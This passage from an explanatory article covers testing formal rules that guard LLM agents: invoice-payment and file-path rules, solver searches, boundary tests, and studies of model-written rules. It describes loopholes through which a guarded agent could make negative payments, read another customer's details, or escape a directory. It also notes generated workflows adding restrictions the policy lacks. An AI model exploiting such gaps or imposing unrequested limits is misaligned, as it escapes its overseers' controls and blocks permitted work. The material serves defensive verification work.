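2. G(pay → (d ≥ 0 ∧ a = t − d))

In the first version, a negative discount disables the check, so the agent can pay any amount. The second version blocks the payment. When given the same query again, the solver still returns "satisfiable" for the first version but returns "unsatisfiable" for the second.

The author can then check whether the rule allows negative payments. The repaired rule accepts a payment of −20.00 on an invoice with a total of 100.00 and a discount of 120.00. Adding the condition d ≤ t prevents this, but the discount must now lie between zero and the total. The total therefore can't be negative, so the rule blocks every credit note. The author can find this problem by repeating the first test with a credit note as the trigger. The company probably needs a separate rule for credit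 notes.

The solver can also compare two versions of a rule by looking for a trace that one accepts and the other rejects. For example, three calls are enough to distinguish the invoice rule with "once in the past" from the corrected rule with "latest": the agent reads the invoice, reads it again after the total has changed, and pays the old amount.

In these searches, the author can limit the length of the trace. If the data conditions use only linear arithmetic, the search then always ends, even for rules that are undecidable in general. But a search limited to four calls can miss a mistake that only appears with a fifth. The repaired invoice rule doesn't have this problem, because each payment depends only on the figures at its own step.

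This test produces examples, so an accountant who can't read temporal logic can still see that a discount of −186.00 should not lead to a payment of 1,426.00. But the solver searches only for outcomes that someone thought to forbid.

### Boundary cases

The third test is a list of traces with known verdicts. For invoice INV-204, with a total of 1,240.00 and a discount of 186.00 unless the table gives other figures, the list could start like this:

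| Case | Correct verdict | Mistake that it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Payment of 1,054.00 | accept | contradictory conditions |
| Payment of 1,053.99 or 1,054.01 | reject | too wide a tolerance |
| Total 100.00, discount 120.00, payment −20.00 | reject | no upper limit on the discount |
| Discounts of 186.00 and 50.00, payment 1,004.00 | accept | subtracting only one discount |
| Total revised to 1,100.00, payment 1,054.00 | reject | accepting any earlier total |
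| Total revised to 1,100.00, payment 914.00 | accept | using the first total |

The rule's author may need to check the contract for the case with two discounts, because "Pay the total minus the discount" doesn't specify how to combine them. If the discounts are 10% and 5%, adding them gives a payment of 1,054.00, while applying the second to the reduced amount gives 1,060.20.

For the path rule, suppose that Ana has confirmed "/home/ana/reports":

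| Path | Correct verdict | Mistake that it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| /home/ana/reports/2026/q3.txt | accept | allowing only files directly in the directory |
| /home/ana/reports-old/a.txt | reject | no slash after the directory's name |
| /home/ana/reports | depends on the tool | no decision about the directory itself |
| /home/ana/reports/../slides/a.txt | reject | no normalisation |
| /home/ana/slides/../reports/q3.txt | accept | no normalisation, or a ban on ".." |
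| /backup/home/ana/reports/q3.txt | reject | `contains` in place of a prefix test |

The author can check whether the list is good enough by breaking the rule on purpose. Changing a = t − d to a = t + d should change at least one verdict. If every invoice on the list had a discount of zero, no verdict would change, because both formulas would give the same payment. When a deliberate mistake changes no verdict, the solver can find the missing case, a trace on which the original and the broken rule differ.

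### Comparing the formula with the real tool

A formula can match its author's intention and still give a different result from the software that calculates the amount due. The fourth test generates random invoices, runs the real software on them in a test environment, and compares its results with the formula's.

Suppose the formula rounds a 15% discount half up, while the software uses banker's rounding. The two methods give different discounts for one in 40 totals, including 19.90. A test with 100 random totals has about an 8% chance of missing the difference. With 500 totals, the chance is about three in a million.

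The range of the inputs matters as much as their number. If the software multiplies the total by 15 in 32-bit arithmetic, the product overflows only for totals above 1,431,655.76, so a million random invoices below 10,000.00 would never trigger the overflow.

Random letters are almost useless for testing paths because they hardly ever spell the name of the confirmed directory. It is better to build paths from a few chosen pieces, such as "reports", "reports-old", "..", an empty component and the name of a symbolic link. The test then calls `write_file` in a disposable copy of the directories and checks where the file was written, which can reveal a link that leads out of the confirmed directory.

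A disagreement between the formula and the software doesn't show which is wrong. If the contract requires banker's rounding, the author should change the formula, not the software.

### Rules written by language models

These tests matter more when a language model writes the rules, because a generated rule can look right but have the wrong meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and identifies this translation step as the bottleneck. It cites a benchmark in which models describe planning problems in a formal language. GPT-4o's descriptions had valid syntax in 96.1% of cases but the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%.

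These figures come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and from planning problems rather than temporal rules, so they are a poor guide to how often current models get temporal rules wrong. They do show that valid syntax is weak evidence of correct meaning. Dantas and colleagues point out that a checker using a wrong formula can report no violation for an unsafe plan.

Winston and colleagues tried four ways of translating an airline's policy of 1,242 words into SMT-LIB:

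| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| A language model writes the rules directly | syntax errors, undefined symbols and incomplete rules |
| The model also receives Z3's error messages and repairs the rules | 50 to 60 lines of valid code, with many essential conditions missing |
| An automated-reasoning tool from Amazon Web Services | about 600 lines, but many rules too weak |
| The same tool with special instructions and manual corrections | the version used in the experiments |

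A language model acting as judge estimated that the third version covered about 95% of the policy. But that version included the faulty 24-hour cancellation rule described in the previous section. A rule can mention a clause of the policy without enforcing it. The second test would have exposed this gap, because the solver could have produced a cancellation of an older booking that the rule allowed. Winston and colleagues found such gaps by running the benchmark, and concluded that people have to review the rules for completeness.

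Kamath and colleagues report a better result with Agent-C rules that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for the simulated shop. When they tested these rules on the ordinary tasks with Qwen3-8B as the agent, conformance and utility were exactly the same as with the handwritten rules.

However, the prompt gave the model a lot of help. It contained the policy, a description of every tool, a finished rule for cancelling orders, and state queries that already did the harder checks. The shop's rules also contain hardly any computed relations.

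The generated rule that controls when the agent may read a customer's details also shows what such a test can miss. It begins with six `Before` predicates joined by "or". Each is about a different tool and holds if the agent never calls that tool. The group therefore checks almost nothing, because it fails only if the agent violates all six in the same run.

The rest of the rule, as printed, requires the agent to have found a customer by email, but not necessarily the customer whose details it reads. The agent could therefore find Ana by email and then read Ben's details. The handwritten rule prevents this by comparing the two user IDs. Kamath and colleagues describe both rules as correct. Ordinary customers have little reason to ask for someone else's details, so the ordinary tasks were unlikely to expose the difference.

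A formal proof doesn't remove the need for review. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model turns the policy into a specification, then writes a checking program in Lean with a proof that the program matches the specification. If the specification leaves out d ≥ 0, the program will approve the payment of 1,426.00 even if the proof is valid. Generated rules can also be too strict. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which generates workflows for agents, warns that they may add restrictions the policy doesn't contain and recommends that the policy's owners review the workflows.

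### Using one description to check another

Two people can write the same rule separately and then ask a solver where their versions differ. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, automate a similar comparison to create test tasks for agents. Their system starts with a manual in ordinary language and a list of tools. A language model, GPT-5.4 in their experiments, invents a task based on part of the manual and writes two things independently:

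- **Trace checks** for this task, which require or forbid particular calls and can specify their order.
- **A symbolic model** of that part of the manual, which gives the conditions that must be true before each tool runs and the changes that it makes.

The checks contain fixed values, while the model can contain arithmetic. For the invoice, a check might require a payment of 1,054.00, and the model might require a payment equal to the total minus the discount. If the language model subtracted incorrectly and wrote 1,064.00 in the check, the check would conflict with the model.

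Z3 searches traces of up to 16 calls for conflicts between the checks and the model. The forward search looks for a trace that passes all the checks but breaks one of the model's conditions, which suggests that the checks are too weak or the model is too strict. The backward search looks for a trace that the model allows but that fails exactly one check, which may mean that this check is too strict. A language model decides what to change, and the system repeats the process for up to five rounds. People can review any remaining conflicts.

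In one example, an agent has to supply a computer monitor from a warehouse. The first set of checks required the agent to look up the inventory and assign someone to fetch the monitor, but didn't specify the order. Z3 found a trace in which the agent assigned the person first, which broke a condition in the model. The system then added a check that the inventory call comes before the assignment.

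As printed, the new check in this repair only requires some inventory call to come before some assignment, so an agent that assigns someone, checks the inventory and assigns someone again would pass. The check language also has an `after` form, which applies to every assignment. It also passes when there are no assignments, but the existing check that requires an assignment would cover that case.

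The system generated 703 tasks. About half passed the forward search within five rounds, and 285 (41%) reached the final benchmark, which covers six domains. That share ranged from 26% for an airline cabin-safety manual with 16,644 words and 148 tools to 71% for an airline customer-service policy with 1,313 words and 14 tools. The language model also made a difference. In one run with the open model Qwen3.6, only 11 of 48 tasks passed after 13 rounds.

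Anand and colleagues inspected every task that passed automatically and removed a few, for example because a check required exact wording. They found no case in which the language model had invented the same thing in both the checks and the model. They did not review the tasks with unresolved conflicts.

The two descriptions can agree and still both miss a case that the manual leaves out. If the manual's only instruction is to pay the total minus the discount, both descriptions may allow a negative discount, and the solver will find no conflict. To catch this, someone has to add the expectation that no payment exceeds the total.
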